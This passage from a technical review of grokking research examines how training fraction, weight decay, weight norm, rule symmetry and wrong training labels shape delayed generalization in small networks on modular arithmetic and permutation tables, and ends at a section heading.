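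Noise from using one seed per configuration is unlikely to account for the trend. When Kataria repeated ten configurations with five seeds each, the times typically varied by about 8%, although one very fast configuration varied by 68%. The fitted formula implies an elevenfold difference in time between the largest and smallest training fractions. Having only four training fractions is a bigger limitation, because they cannot show whether the time follows a power law throughout or rises more steeply than that below 30%.

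### "Never" and "not yet"

A run that ends without generalizing shows only that the network needed more steps than it got, which is weak evidence at the lowest training fractions. Hu and colleagues' network needed 9,100 steps with 30% of the addition table. If the time grew by 40–50% for each percentage point removed, as on S5, a network with 15% would need between 1.4 and 4 million steps. They stopped training after 25,000 epochs, or 25,000 steps if each batch held the whole training set. A failure to generalize by then is what we would expect from exponential growth as well as from a threshold.

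Researchers have mistaken delayed generalization for permanent failure before. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 59 while holding the overall size of the weights 30% above the level at which generalization normally occurs. In an earlier report, with a limit of 20,000 steps, they had concluded that keeping the weights this large prevented generalization. When they raised the limit to 30,000 steps, at least 12 of 16 seeds generalized at every learning rate they tried. In a further test with a limit of 160,000 steps, all 12 seeds generalized.

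Comparing results at several step limits would help show whether a threshold exists, which a single longer limit cannot prove. If the time to generalize grows by 40–50% for each percentage point removed from the training fraction, every tenfold increase in the limit should lower the smallest sufficient fraction by about six points. If there is a threshold at 24%, as in the illustration, a tenfold increase would lower the smallest sufficient fraction from 25% to 24.1%, and another tenfold increase would make almost no difference. At the 40–50% growth rate, raising the limit from 100,000 to 500,000 steps in the original experiments should have lowered the smallest sufficient fraction for S5 by four or five points, so any threshold fraction should be reported with its step limit.

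Varma and colleagues avoided the wait for generalization by taking networks that had already generalized on modular addition and training them further on a smaller part of the table. Below a critical amount of data, the networks lost their ability to answer held-out questions, which the researchers call ungrokking. They propose that memorizing more entries takes larger weights, while the general rule takes weights of the same size however many entries there are. With little data, memorization therefore needs smaller weights than the rule does, and weight decay pushes the networks toward it.

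This is stronger evidence for "never" than a run that ends before the network generalizes, because here the network starts with the rule and training removes it. The result applies to networks trained with weight decay and shows the point at which they can no longer keep the rule. Learning the rule from scratch may take more data than keeping it.

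## How weight decay and other training choices change the delay

Power and colleagues also used S5 to compare training methods, and weight decay made the biggest difference. Later experiments suggest that weight decay helps largely by speeding up generalization. Networks can generalize without it, but some take hundreds of thousands of steps longer.

### Nine ways to train on S5

Power and colleagues trained the same transformer in nine ways, each at many training fractions, with three seeds and a limit of 100,000 steps. The simplest variant uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay. Each step uses a minibatch, a random part of the training set (512 equations, or half the training set if that is smaller).

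| Variant | Difference from the simplest variant |
|---|---|
| Adam, minibatches | none |
| Adam, full batch | every step uses the whole training set |
| Adam, full batch, update noise | as above, plus a random shift of about 0.001 to every weight at each step |
| Adam, weight noise | random shifts of about 0.01 to the weights whenever the network computes an answer |
| Adam, dropout | random 10% of the signals leaving each block switched off |
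| Adam, lower learning rate | 0.0003 |
| Adam, higher learning rate | 0.003 |
| AdamW, decay towards zero | weight decay of 1 |
| AdamW, decay towards the start | weight decay of 1, pulling each weight towards its initial value |

The paper's main text mentions full-batch and stochastic gradient descent, but its detailed list contains only Adam and AdamW, so the comparison doesn't cover plain gradient descent.

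All nine variants reached 100% training accuracy within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, so failure to fit the training data doesn't explain any poor results on held-out entries. Weight decay towards zero cut the amount of data needed to generalize by more than half compared with most other variants. Decay towards the initial weights also helped, but less. Power and colleagues conclude that a preference for small weights, which seems to suit these tasks, explains part of the benefit of weight decay but not all of it.

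Adding noise also helped. The update noise was about as large as the learning rate, and Adam rarely moves a weight by much more than that in one step. If the gradients did not correct it, the noise would move a typical weight about 0.3 away from its starting point over 100,000 steps.

A minibatch gradient is noisy because it only estimates the gradient on the whole training set. Power and colleagues suggest that this noise may drive grokking. But some of their full-batch runs, with no added noise and no dropout, still generalized at high training fractions, so minibatch noise isn't necessary, though it can help.

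The network generalized only when the learning rate was within a range spanning about a factor of ten. Those runs had no weight decay, so the learning rate affected only the size of the gradient steps. With AdamW's weight decay, it would also have changed how fast the weights shrink.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward weight decay. Power and colleagues had tuned their standard settings, which include a weight decay of 1, on S5 and modular addition, but they list only one strength of dropout and one of each kind of noise. The comparison therefore shows that a decay of 1 beat 10% dropout on S5, but not that weight decay beats dropout in general. Three seeds per setting are enough to detect a halving of the data needed, but not to rank variants with similar results.

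### Less data, earlier generalization and a shorter delay

The S5 comparison measures how much data a network needs in order to generalize within 100,000 steps. It is easy to mistake this for a measurement of the delay. A change in training can affect any of these quantities:

- **Data needed:** the smallest training fraction at which the network generalizes within a given step limit.
- **Generalization time:** the step at which validation accuracy reaches a threshold, for a given training fraction.
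- **Delay:** the generalization time minus the time taken to fit the training entries.

Faster generalization can reduce the data needed without changing what the network could eventually learn from the data. For example, validation accuracy in the published division run was barely above chance after 100,000 steps, so on a graph like the one for S5, the network would have appeared to need more than half the table.

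Networks with weight decay may simply have finished before the training limit, so the S5 result does not establish that weight decay lets a network learn from training sets that would otherwise be too small. Repeating all nine variants with a much longer limit would help settle this, but Power and colleagues report no such test.

The delay can also change while the generalization time stays the same. Suppose that a network fits its training data at step 1,000 and generalizes at step 4,000. A change that slows memorization to step 3,000 would cut the delay from 3,000 steps to 1,000, but the network would not generalize any earlier. This hardly matters when the delay is close to a million steps. It matters much more for strongly regularized networks, which can generalize within a few thousand steps. (Regularization is a general term for methods, such as weight decay and dropout, that discourage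 a network from merely fitting its training data.)

### How AdamW shrinks the weights

At each step, AdamW changes a weight w as follows:

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and m and v are Adam's running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, corrected for the first few steps. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero.

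In the standard setting, η is 0.001 and λ is 1, so the last term removes 0.1% of the weight at every step. With no opposing gradient, the weight would shrink to 0.999ⁿ of its original size after n steps, halving about every 693 steps. Over a run of 100,000 steps, it would halve about 144 times, leaving almost nothing of its initial value.

In practice, gradients oppose the decay, and a weight stays where it is when m / (√v + ε) equals −λw, so that the two terms cancel. The magnitude of this ratio is rarely much larger than 1, and it is close to zero if gradients from different batches keep pointing in opposite directions. With a decay of 1, a weight therefore stays at 0.5 only if the gradients oppose the decay fairly consistently. With a decay of 0.1, a ratio one tenth as large is enough.

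With decay towards the initial weights, the last term uses each weight's distance from its starting value instead of w, so that distance would halve every 693 steps.

An older method of weight decay adds λw to the gradient before Adam calculates its averages. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) explains that multiplying Adam's whole input by a constant barely changes the step, so the effect of decay depends on its size relative to the gradient. Once a network has memorized its training data, the gradient can be so small that even weak decay produces large steps. The same value of λ can therefore have very different effects in two papers.

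### Generalization time and the strength of decay

If a network generalizes once its weights have shrunk from an overall size W₀ to a smaller size W₁, weight decay alone would shrink them that far in about ln(W₀/W₁) / (ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay strength. Halving the weight decay would double the delay. *Omnigrok* (2022) predicted this inverse relation and tested it on transformers learning modular addition. The relation held roughly, but networks with very weak decay generalized sooner than predicted, and very strong decay disrupted training.

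A sweep with unusually long runs gives clearer evidence. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained transformers to add and multiply modulo 97 at the same time, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and half of the entries in each operation's table. The table below gives the average step, over three seeds, at which validation accuracy on addition reached 90%. The last column is that step divided by the half-life of a weight under weight decay alone.

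| Weight decay | Half-life in steps | Steps to 90% | Half-lives elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 693 | 13,333 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 1,386 | 16,267 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 2,310 | 28,467 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 3,465 | 45,167 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 6,931 | 97,967 | 14 |

At weight decays between 0.1 and 0.5, the networks needed 12 to 14 half-lives, so the delay was nearly inversely proportional to the decay. At a decay of 1 they needed more half-lives, so doubling the decay from 0.5 to 1 shortened the delay by only about 3,000 steps.

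*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) derives the inverse relation between weight decay and the delay exactly for linear models. In these models, some combinations of weights don't affect any answer on the training data, so the training loss has no influence on them. Only weight decay can remove them, at a rate set by ηλ, the learning rate times the weight decay. Some of these combinations do affect held-out answers, and the model generalizes as they fade.

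Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, propose that weight decay also helps the network to build something new. Because decay keeps pulling the weights towards zero, the outputs always fall slightly short of their targets, even when every training answer is correct. For a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, the shortfall in any given pattern of outputs is approximately

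2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

as a fraction of the target, where Λ measures how strongly small changes in the weights can move the outputs along that pattern. (The formula assumes a suitable scaling of the loss, and that Λ stays fixed during the initial fit.) If Λ is 198 times λ, the shortfall is 1%. If Λ is only twice λ, it is 50%. The largest relative errors therefore remain in patterns that the network represents poorly, and for modular addition these can include the ones it needs for the general rule. In the theory, the remaining error gradually strengthens those patterns, again over a time proportional to 1/(ηλ).

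Pracher and colleagues tested the timing by training 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23 for 24,000 steps each, using an 84-by-90 grid of learning rates and weight decays. Among the networks that generalized, the time at which validation accuracy first reached 10% followed the predicted relation. Transformers on a smaller grid also followed it, with a threshold of 80%. But the timing alone cannot confirm the mechanism, because linear models can produce the same relation without building new internal features.

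Changing the decay during training also changes the outcome. In *Thermodynamic Weight Decay* (2026), the researchers trained a transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97, with a decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0003. When they raised the decay to 1.0 at epoch 3,049, validation accuracy passed 95% 284 epochs later. A run without the change had not generalized by epoch 4,000, but it may just have been slow, since at about nine steps per epoch, 4,000 epochs amount to only 1.6 half-lives at the original setting.

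Weight decay has a weaker effect in Kataria's formula than in an inverse relation. Generalization time is proportional to λ^−0.64, where λ is the weight decay, so doubling λ saves about 36% of the steps instead of half. But in many of the runs the formula is based on, generalization came soon after memorization, so stronger decay had little delay to remove.

### Whether weight decay is necessary

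In the original grokking study, Power and colleagues found weight decay particularly effective, but their best-known run used none. Later papers sometimes overstate this finding. For example, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) write in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that weight decay "proved essential" in the original study.

The stronger claim, that grokking requires weight decay, may come from later work. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization. Xu's networks also failed to generalize without weight decay in runs of 50,000 to 250,000 steps, and Xu concludes that weight decay is essential for learning several tasks at once. But the pattern in Xu's table suggests that even with a weight decay of 0.03, the networks would need about 300,000 steps to generalize.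 Their failure to do so within 250,000 steps without weight decay is therefore weak evidence that they never would.

In the closest check on the original experiments, *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, May 2026) reran OpenAI's published code on addition modulo 97, training on 40% of the examples. The paper compared weight decay of 0, 1 and 2, and counted a network as generalizing when its validation accuracy reached 99%.

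| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | some seeds needed more than 500,000 steps |
| 1 | generalized after 3,398 steps on average |
| 2 | generalized after 1,528 steps on average |

With either strength of weight decay, every network of the standard size generalized within 6,000 steps. The slowest networks without decay took over 140 times as long as the average network with a decay of 1. Because the training fraction was the same throughout, this comparison directly measures earlier generalization, which the S5 comparison could not do.

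At a weight decay of 2, there was no pronounced period of overfitting and the delay nearly vanished, so these networks barely grokked in the usual sense. The two averages correspond to 4.9 half-lives at a decay of 1 and 4.4 at a decay of 2, in line with the inverse relation. Stronger decay made a smaller network, with a single layer of width 64, perform worse. Its mean validation accuracy after 6,000 steps was 80% at a decay of 1 and 17% at a decay of 2.

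The runs without weight decay still had some regularization, because the settings included 10% dropout. Some of these runs were also well above chance after 6,000 steps, when their mean validation accuracy was 32.5%. They still show that a network trained without weight decay can need far more steps to generalize but do so eventually.

Other researchers have also found that generalization can come late without weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked modular arithmetic under Adam without weight decay, while the overall size of their weights kept increasing. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which the same delay can occur. Regularization in that model affects the delay and determines whether it can reach a given accuracy on new data.

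Something other than weight decay must keep such networks changing. Gromov describes one proposal, that training with Adam and no regularization has to go through a "slingshot", a sudden explosion in the training loss, before generalization improves. Its proponents had seen large increases in the size of the weights. Gromov did not, although the weights in Gromov's networks did start to grow as grokking began.

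Computer arithmetic can also make weight decay look more necessary than it is. As the outputs of a network without decay become more extreme, the combined probability of the wrong answers to a training example eventually falls below about one in 17 million. Standard 32-bit arithmetic then rounds the probability of the right answer to exactly 1, so the computed loss is zero and the example no longer produces a useful gradient. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) calls this Softmax Collapse, after the function that turns outputs into probabilities. In runs without weight decay where validation accuracy began to rise and then abruptly stopped, the researchers found that rounding had eliminated the gradients from a large share of the examples. More training steps may not help such a run.

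### A claimed cut-off at a decay of about 1

In September 2026, Kataria went much further, proposing from the sweep of feed-forward networks described earlier that generalization is "structurally suppressed regardless of training duration" below a critical weight decay of about 1.0. Nearly all the networks with a decay of 1 or 3 generalized, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1, the lowest value in the sweep.

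Kataria's own results contradict a strict cut-off. In reruns with five seeds each, a network with a decay of 0.1 learned division with every seed, in about 13,000 steps on average. Several configurations with a decay of 0.3 also succeeded with every seed, in roughly 1,000 to 11,000 steps. Kataria chose the reruns to cover a range of generalization times, so they don't measure how often weak decay works, but they show that a decay well below 1 does not prevent generalization.

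The 150,000-step limit probably accounts for some of the failures. The division network that took 13,000 steps was trained on half the table at a learning rate of 0.003. With 30% of the table and a learning rate of 0.001, Kataria's formula predicts about 64,000 steps. If time is instead inversely proportional to the learning rate, as in Pracher and colleagues' theory, the prediction is about 112,000. Both predictions are under the limit, but the formula's predictions are typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and sometimes by a factor of three. Kataria also notes that at this learning rate and decay, random variation can determine whether a network generalizes before the limit.

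Results from other networks show that a limit of this size can easily make slow runs look like failures. When Xu trained transformers on three tasks at once with a weight decay of 0.1, one seed generalized on all three just before step 150,000, but the other two seeds took about 163,000 and 228,000 steps to learn addition. Both would have counted as failures under Kataria's criterion, as would the original division run.

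Slowness may not explain all of the failures, however. Training broke down in 28 of Kataria's configurations, all with high learning rates and low decay, and more steps would not have fixed those. At a learning rate of 0.03 and a decay of 0.1, weight decay alone halves a weight every 231 steps, so a network that trained normally at those settings had about 650 half-lives in which to generalize. If it still failed, the cause was probably something other than slowness.

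The apparent cut-off also varies widely between set-ups. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, estimated it at about 0.016 for transformers on addition modulo 97 and about 0.05 for a feed-forward network, which are about 60 and 20 times lower than Kataria's value. Verma ties these estimates to a particular length of training and does not claim that networks need weight decay to generalize. Longer training should lower the apparent cut-off, because networks with weaker decay would have time to generalize.

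### Holding the weights at a fixed size

Weight decay speeds up generalization either because it makes the weights smaller or because of something else that changes along with them. Comparing different strengths of decay does not show which. In June 2026, Truong and colleagues tested this by directly controlling the weight norm, a measure of the size of the weights equal to the square root of the sum of their squares.

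They first let feed-forward networks learn addition modulo 59 in the ordinary way, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. The weight norm rose while a network memorized its training data, then fell. Validation accuracy reached 90% when the norm was close to 55, whether the network trained on 30% or 65% of the examples. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* similarly reports that networks with two different activation functions (the nonlinear operation applied inside each unit) generalized at almost the same average weight size, although one kind took 6.9 times as long. Neither observation shows that weight size causes generalization, because it could be a by-product of the actual cause.

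In the test, Truong and colleagues waited until a network had memorized its training data, then multiplied all the weight matrices by a common factor after every step to keep the norm at a chosen level. Networks in different conditions started from the same initial weights and had the same training data. The table gives the median number of steps to 90% validation accuracy over 16 seeds, with a training fraction of 40%.

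| Norm held at | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% below the usual level | 1,492 | 587 |
| the usual level | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 15% above | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 30% above | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Over most of this range, each increase of ten percentage points in the norm roughly doubled the generalization time. Repeatedly rescaling the weights to their usual norm caused no comparable delay, so the rescaling itself was not responsible. A single rescaling had little effect because the norm soon drifted back, which indicates that the weights had to stay large to delay generalization.

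This is good evidence that weight size affects the timing in these networks. It also shows that a network can generalize without its weights shrinking. AdamW's decay multiplies every weight matrix by 0.999, but the rescaling cancels that factor almost exactly, and the networks still generalized with a constant norm. Preventing the weights from growing was enough, which may partly explain why decay towards the initial weights also helped on S5.

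Truong and colleagues also argue that weak regularization alone does not explain the long delays at high norms, because no setting of weight decay produces networks with such large weights. However, the comparison behind this argument included only decays of 1 and above, and their own measurements at a lower decay weaken it. Networks that trained freely with a decay of 0.3 generalized at a norm of about 63, the same as in the condition 15% above the usual level.

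The effect of the weight norm on the delay also depends on whether the network uses layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size. Standard transformers, including the design that Power and colleagues used, have it. Doubling the weights that feed into such a layer barely changes its output, so their size has little effect on the network's answers. In a small attention network without layer normalization, Truong and colleagues found that holding the weight norm 15% above its usual level, rather than 15% below, increased the generalization time from 718 steps to 73,966. With layer normalization, holding any one group of weights above its usual size at most doubled the generalization time. Verma reduced the weight norm once, partway through training, in transformers with layer normalization and saw no clear effect on how the attention heads developed.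 All 19 networks that trained successfully after the change went on to generalize.

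## Which operation tables the networks could complete

Most of the experiments on training fraction and weight decay used S5, addition or division. Power and colleagues also trained their standard transformer on a wider set of operation tables to see which it could complete. It failed on some even with 95% of the entries in the training set. The length of a rule's formula was a poor predictor of how hard its table was to complete.

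### Twelve operations

Nine of the rules use arithmetic modulo 97 and three use permutations from S5. For each rule, the researchers trained networks at a range of training fractions, with three seeds per fraction and the usual limit of 100,000 steps. They averaged the best validation accuracy each network reached.

| Operation | Does swapping x and y change the answer? | What Power and colleagues report |
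|---|---|---|
| x + y | no | tends to need less data than x − y |
| x − y | yes | needs about as much data as x/y |
| x/y, for y ≠ 0 | yes | needs about as much data as x − y |
| x/y if y is odd, x − y if y is even | yes | generalizes |
| x² + y² | no | symmetric, so tends to need less data |
| x² + xy + y² | no | tends to need less data than the rule below |
| x² + xy + y² + x | yes | tends to need more data than the rule above |
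| x³ + xy | yes | plotted without comment |
| x³ + xy² + y | yes | fails at every fraction up to 95% |
| xy in S5 | yes | generalizes |
| xyx and xyx⁻¹ in S5 (x⁻¹ undoes x) | yes | plotted without comment |

The paper presents these results as curves and does not list the smallest sufficient fraction for each rule. The curves show averages, so a value of 67% could come from three tables that are each two-thirds right, or from two complete tables and one near chance. As in the S5 comparison, the step limit can also make a rule the networks learn slowly look as if it needs more data. Power and colleagues report that "intuitively more complicated and less symmetrical" operations generally need a larger training fraction, but they don't define "complicated".

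### Multiplication is addition with the names changed

Modulo 5, the powers of 2 include every number except zero: 2⁰ is 1, 2¹ is 2, 2² is 4, and 2³ is 8, which leaves remainder 3. The next power, 16, leaves remainder 1 again, so the remainders repeat every four powers. Multiplying two powers adds their exponents. For 4 × 3, the exponents 2 and 3 add up to 5, which is 1 modulo 4, and 2¹ is 2. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which also leaves remainder 2.

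Here is the whole table, with the exponents in brackets:

| × | 1 (0) | 2 (1) | 4 (2) | 3 (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (0)** | 1 (0) | 2 (1) | 4 (2) | 3 (3) |
| **2 (1)** | 2 (1) | 4 (2) | 3 (3) | 1 (0) |
| **4 (2)** | 4 (2) | 3 (3) | 1 (0) | 2 (1) |
| **3 (3)** | 3 (3) | 1 (0) | 2 (1) | 4 (2) |

The numbers outside the brackets are the multiplication table modulo 5 without zero. The numbers inside are the addition table modulo 4.

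Every prime p has at least one number whose powers give all p − 1 non-zero remainders. For 97, one such number is 5. Multiplying powers of 5 adds their exponents, so the table for multiplication modulo 97, without zero, is the table for addition modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. The two tables are therefore equivalent for a network that receives only arbitrary symbols. Division matches subtraction in the same way, because dividing powers subtracts their exponents.

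Power and colleagues found that x − y and x/y needed about the same amount of data. The two tables have nearly the same structure, but the subtraction was modulo 97 rather than 96, and the division table has an extra row, for x = 0, in which every answer is 0. If the tables were exact copies, any difference in the data needed would be due to chance, so the result is mainly a check on the experiment.

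Later researchers found the shared structure inside trained networks. Park, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*, froze the middle layers of a network that had learned addition and retrained only the input and output layers. With 5,000 training entries, the new network learned multiplication in about 3,900 steps on average, compared with 20,400 from scratch. Division took about 4,100 steps with the middle layers of a subtraction network and 35,500 without them. The times varied widely between runs, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

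The equivalence explains why multiplication networks can appear to lack the regular waves found in the weights of addition networks. A wave that is regular when the numbers are listed by exponent looks scrambled when they are listed by size, and its strength spreads evenly over all the frequencies. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, listed the numbers by size. They found that addition networks used waves of a few frequencies, while multiplication networks used all frequencies about equally. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) listed the numbers by exponent and found regular waves in multiplication networks too.

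### Why symmetric rules need less data

Power and colleagues suggest that a transformer can easily learn a symmetric rule by ignoring which symbol came first. Each training entry then also gives the answer to its mirror image, so training on 30% of the table gives the answers to about 51% of it.

The table for x² + y² has even more repetition. A number and its negative have the same square, so there are only 49 possible squares modulo 97, and the 9,409 entries cover only 1,225 different pairs of squares, ignoring order.

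Furuta and colleagues' results allow a cleaner comparison, because some of their rules differ mainly in symmetry. The rule 2a + b is addition with the symbols for the first number renamed. Their transformers learned a + b from 30% of the table but needed 50% for 2a + b. The rule ab + a + b equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, which is multiplication with both inputs renamed in the same way, and 30% was enough. In ab + b, which equals (a + 1)b, only the first input is renamed, and the networks needed 50%. Asymmetry does not always raise the requirement this much, however, since 30% was also enough for a − b.

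The advantage should also depend on the type of network, as Power and colleagues suspected. The networks in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* have separate weights for the first and second input. For them, subtraction is addition with the second set of symbols renamed, so neither operation should be easier to learn.

### Scoring well without the rule

Symmetry also makes validation accuracy harder to interpret. If a random fraction f of the table is used for training, the mirror image (8, 3) of a held-out pair (3, 8) is in the training set with probability about f. A network that has memorized its training entries and learned only that order does not matter will therefore have a validation accuracy of about f. With half of the addition table in training, such a network would score about 50% even though it cannot add, compared with the 1% expected from guessing.

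Furuta and colleagues' results for two similar rules show how much this can matter. The table gives the best accuracy on held-out entries, averaged over three seeds, in runs of up to 300,000 steps.

| Training fraction | a² + ab + b² | a² + ab + b² + a |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 4.8% |
| 40% | 47% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 56% | 10% |
| 60% | 65% | 13% |
| 70% | 74% | 17% |
| 80% | generalized | 42% |
| 90% | generalized | 67% |

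When trained on up to 70% of the table, the networks scored only four to seven points higher on the symmetric rule than mirror images alone would give. Adding one asymmetric term to the rule removed most of that partial success.

Networks do not always learn symmetry first. Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, trained a transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113 and checked whether it gave the same answer to a + b and b + a. Its answers did not consistently match, even for training pairs, until it generalized. When they penalized the network for giving different outputs for the two orders, it generalized sooner.

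Repeated entries may also explain some very high scores that Park and colleagues list as failures. For x² + xy + y², accuracy ended at 93.2% with 7,000 training entries and 97.4% with 8,000. A network that memorized the training entries, copied them to their mirror images, and guessed the rest would get 93.3% and 97.7% of the whole table right. For x² + y² + x + y, most entries have seven copies elsewhere in the table. With 4,000 training entries, copying would give 98.4% accuracy, and Park and colleagues report 98.6%.

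These matches hold only if the score includes the training entries. The paper describes testing on the other entries alone, where copying would give only about 74% and 85% for the first rule. If the score covers the whole table, these networks had probably learned which entries repeat each other and little else. With 9,000 entries of x² + xy + y², copying would pass the 99% threshold that Park and colleagues use for grokking.

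An experimenter can avoid the problem with mirror images by putting both members of each pair in the training set or both in the held-out set. For Power and colleagues' symmetric rules, the safest evidence of generalization is a held-out score close to 100% after training on a small fraction of the table.

### The rule that failed and the mixed rule that worked

At a training fraction of 95%, the table for x³ + xy² + y has only about 470 blanks, but the networks still could not fill them in within 100,000 steps. Power and colleagues concluded that the networks had memorized the training entries without finding any real patterns, as if the answers were random.

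However, changing the sign of both x and y changes the sign of the answer, because every term contains an odd number of factors. A network that had learned only this pattern could have filled in about 95% of the blanks by copying the answer for −x and −y and changing its sign. The pattern is harder to find than symmetry, since the network must first learn which symbols are negatives of each other.

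The networks learned the mixed rule, although it takes longer to write down than x³ + xy² + y. It divides x by y when y is odd and subtracts y from x when y is even, so 6 combined with either 3 or 4 gives 2. The table has 48 columns of division and 49 of subtraction. The network has to learn which symbols for y belong to each group and treat x differently in each, but it can learn the rule for each half separately. The shorter formula doesn't divide the table into two easy parts like this.

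*Grokking Modular Polynomials* proposes a more precise test. According to its hypothesis, networks can learn any rule of the form

h(g₁(x) + g₂(y))

where the functions g₁ and g₂ each transform one input and h transforms the sum. Multiplication without zero has this form, because g₁ and g₂ can turn the numbers into exponents and h can turn the total back into a number. So does x² + y², but x³ + xy² + y does not. To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained two-layer networks on half of the table for rules of this form, then made a small change to each rule. These are the validation accuracies modulo 97:

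| Rule of this form | Accuracy | Changed rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4x + y²)³ | 100% | (4x + y²)³ + xy | 2.3% |
| (2x + 3y)⁴ | 100% | (2x + 3y)⁴ − x² | 3.9% |
| (5x³ + 2y⁴)² | 100% | (5x³ + 2y⁴)² − y | 72.3% |

Every network reached 100% accuracy on its training entries. Copying, rather than partial learning of the rule, can explain the 72.3% accuracy on held-out entries in the last table. Modulo 97, the numbers x, 35x and 61x have the same cube, so their rows in that table are identical. With half the table in training, there is a 75% chance that at least one of a held-out entry's two copies is in the training set. Modulo 23, no two numbers have the same cube, and accuracy on the same rule was 2.6%.

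The experiments support the hypothesis, but this form does not fully separate the rules that networks can learn from those they cannot. Power and colleagues' transformers learned the mixed rule, which lacks the form because no single renaming turns both subtraction and division into addition. Gromov sorts modular functions more loosely into those that networks learn easily, those that take a lot of data and time, and those that the network designs tried so far cannot learn.

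### Attempts to rescue the failed rule

Furuta and colleagues trained networks on x³ + xy² + y for three times as many steps as Power and colleagues had. Accuracy rose from 4% at a training fraction of 30% to 18% at 90%, so the networks learned something but were still far from completing the table. On the related rule x³ + xy, networks generalized only at a training fraction of 90%.

A reader in a forum thread, *The grokking challenge?*, suggested teaching a network simple operations first and then adding layers for the harder ones. Furuta and colleagues tried something similar with networks that had learned addition, subtraction or multiplication. They froze either the embeddings or the layers that process them, and trained the rest on a new rule. None of the six combinations worked for x³ + xy² + y. Freezing also prevented networks from learning x³ + xy at 90%, which they could learn from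 scratch. The test differs from the reader's proposal because a frozen part cannot adapt to the harder rule.

Training on x³ + xy² + y together with (x + y)³ helped more. Accuracy on the hard rule improved, but it levelled off before the network had completed the table.

The original transformer may have failed on x³ + xy² + y because training did not find a solution, rather than because the network could not represent one. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* gives hand-calculated weights for networks that compute similar rules, such as 2x⁴y + x²y² + 3xy³. One part of each network computes the terms by adding exponents, and another part adds up the terms. These networks answered every entry correctly for all six rules tested, though according to the paper, ordinary training does not learn any of them. The tests did not include x³ + xy² + y, and the networks differ in design from the original transformer,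 so the result does not prove that the transformer could represent that rule.

### Wrong answers in the training set

Power and colleagues' networks could memorize up to 3,000 wrong answers in the training set. The researchers tested how wrong answers affect generalization by including 10, 100, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 of them in the training set and leaving the validation set unchanged.

The researchers had thought that a network might learn the rule and ignore the exceptions, or that it might memorize the exceptions and fail to generalize because the rule and exceptions together are so much more complicated. Every network memorized the wrong answers it was trained on, but generalization failed only in some conditions. Up to 1,000 wrong answers did little harm, while larger numbers clearly reduced the range of training fractions at which the networks generalized.

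The paper does not say which operation this was. In half of a table modulo 97, 1,000 wrong answers would be about 21% of the training set, and 3,000 would be about 64%. A network can therefore learn the rule while still memorizing many exceptions to it.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, found that weight decay can make a network discard wrong answers it was trained on. They trained two-layer networks on half of the addition table modulo 97, with 35% of the training answers replaced at random. Without weight decay, accuracy was close to 100% on both the training set and the held-out entries. With a weight decay of 15, held-out accuracy was still 100%, but training accuracy ended at about 65%, the share of training answers that were right. For the other 35%, the network gave the true sum instead of the answer it had been trained on.

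This is consistent with Power and colleagues, who report only that training accuracy reached 100% at some point. With regularization, Doshi and colleagues' networks also reached high training accuracy first, then lost the wrong answers after they had generalized. Doshi and colleagues also used far stronger weight decay. At their learning rate of 0.01, a decay of 15 would on its own halve a weight about every four steps, compared with every 693 steps in Power and colleagues' standard settings. At a decay of 20, Doshi and colleagues' networks generalized and then lost everything they had learned, including the rule, as their weights shrank towards zero.

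Doshi and colleagues removed units one at a time from a network trained without weight decay to see where it stored the exceptions. They ranked the units by how regular the waves in their weights were. When they removed the least regular units first, the network reproduced fewer of the wrong answers in its training data, but its held-out accuracy stayed high. Removing the most regular units first had the opposite effect. So the network stored the rule and the exceptions largely in different units.

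With even more wrong answers, a network may learn much of the rule even if its answers don't reflect it. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on half of the addition table modulo 113, with 80% of the training answers wrong, so the correct training answers made up about 10% of the full table. The networks answered held-out questions poorly, but when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each unit, accuracy became nearly perfect. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a similar result: idealized networks built from the waves in trained networks scored 95.8%, while the trained networks scored 0.40%.

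Some of that accuracy comes from the researchers' knowledge. They knew that regular waves can solve modular addition, and they discarded or replaced everything else. But the waves also have to line up for the two inputs and the answer, and that alignment came from training.

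## What embeddings and flatness measurements showed

Power and colleagues also examined some of their trained networks directly. They plotted the weights for each symbol and measured how sensitive the loss was to small changes in the weights. They made both observations after training and did not intervene to test cause and effect.

### The number line in steps of 8

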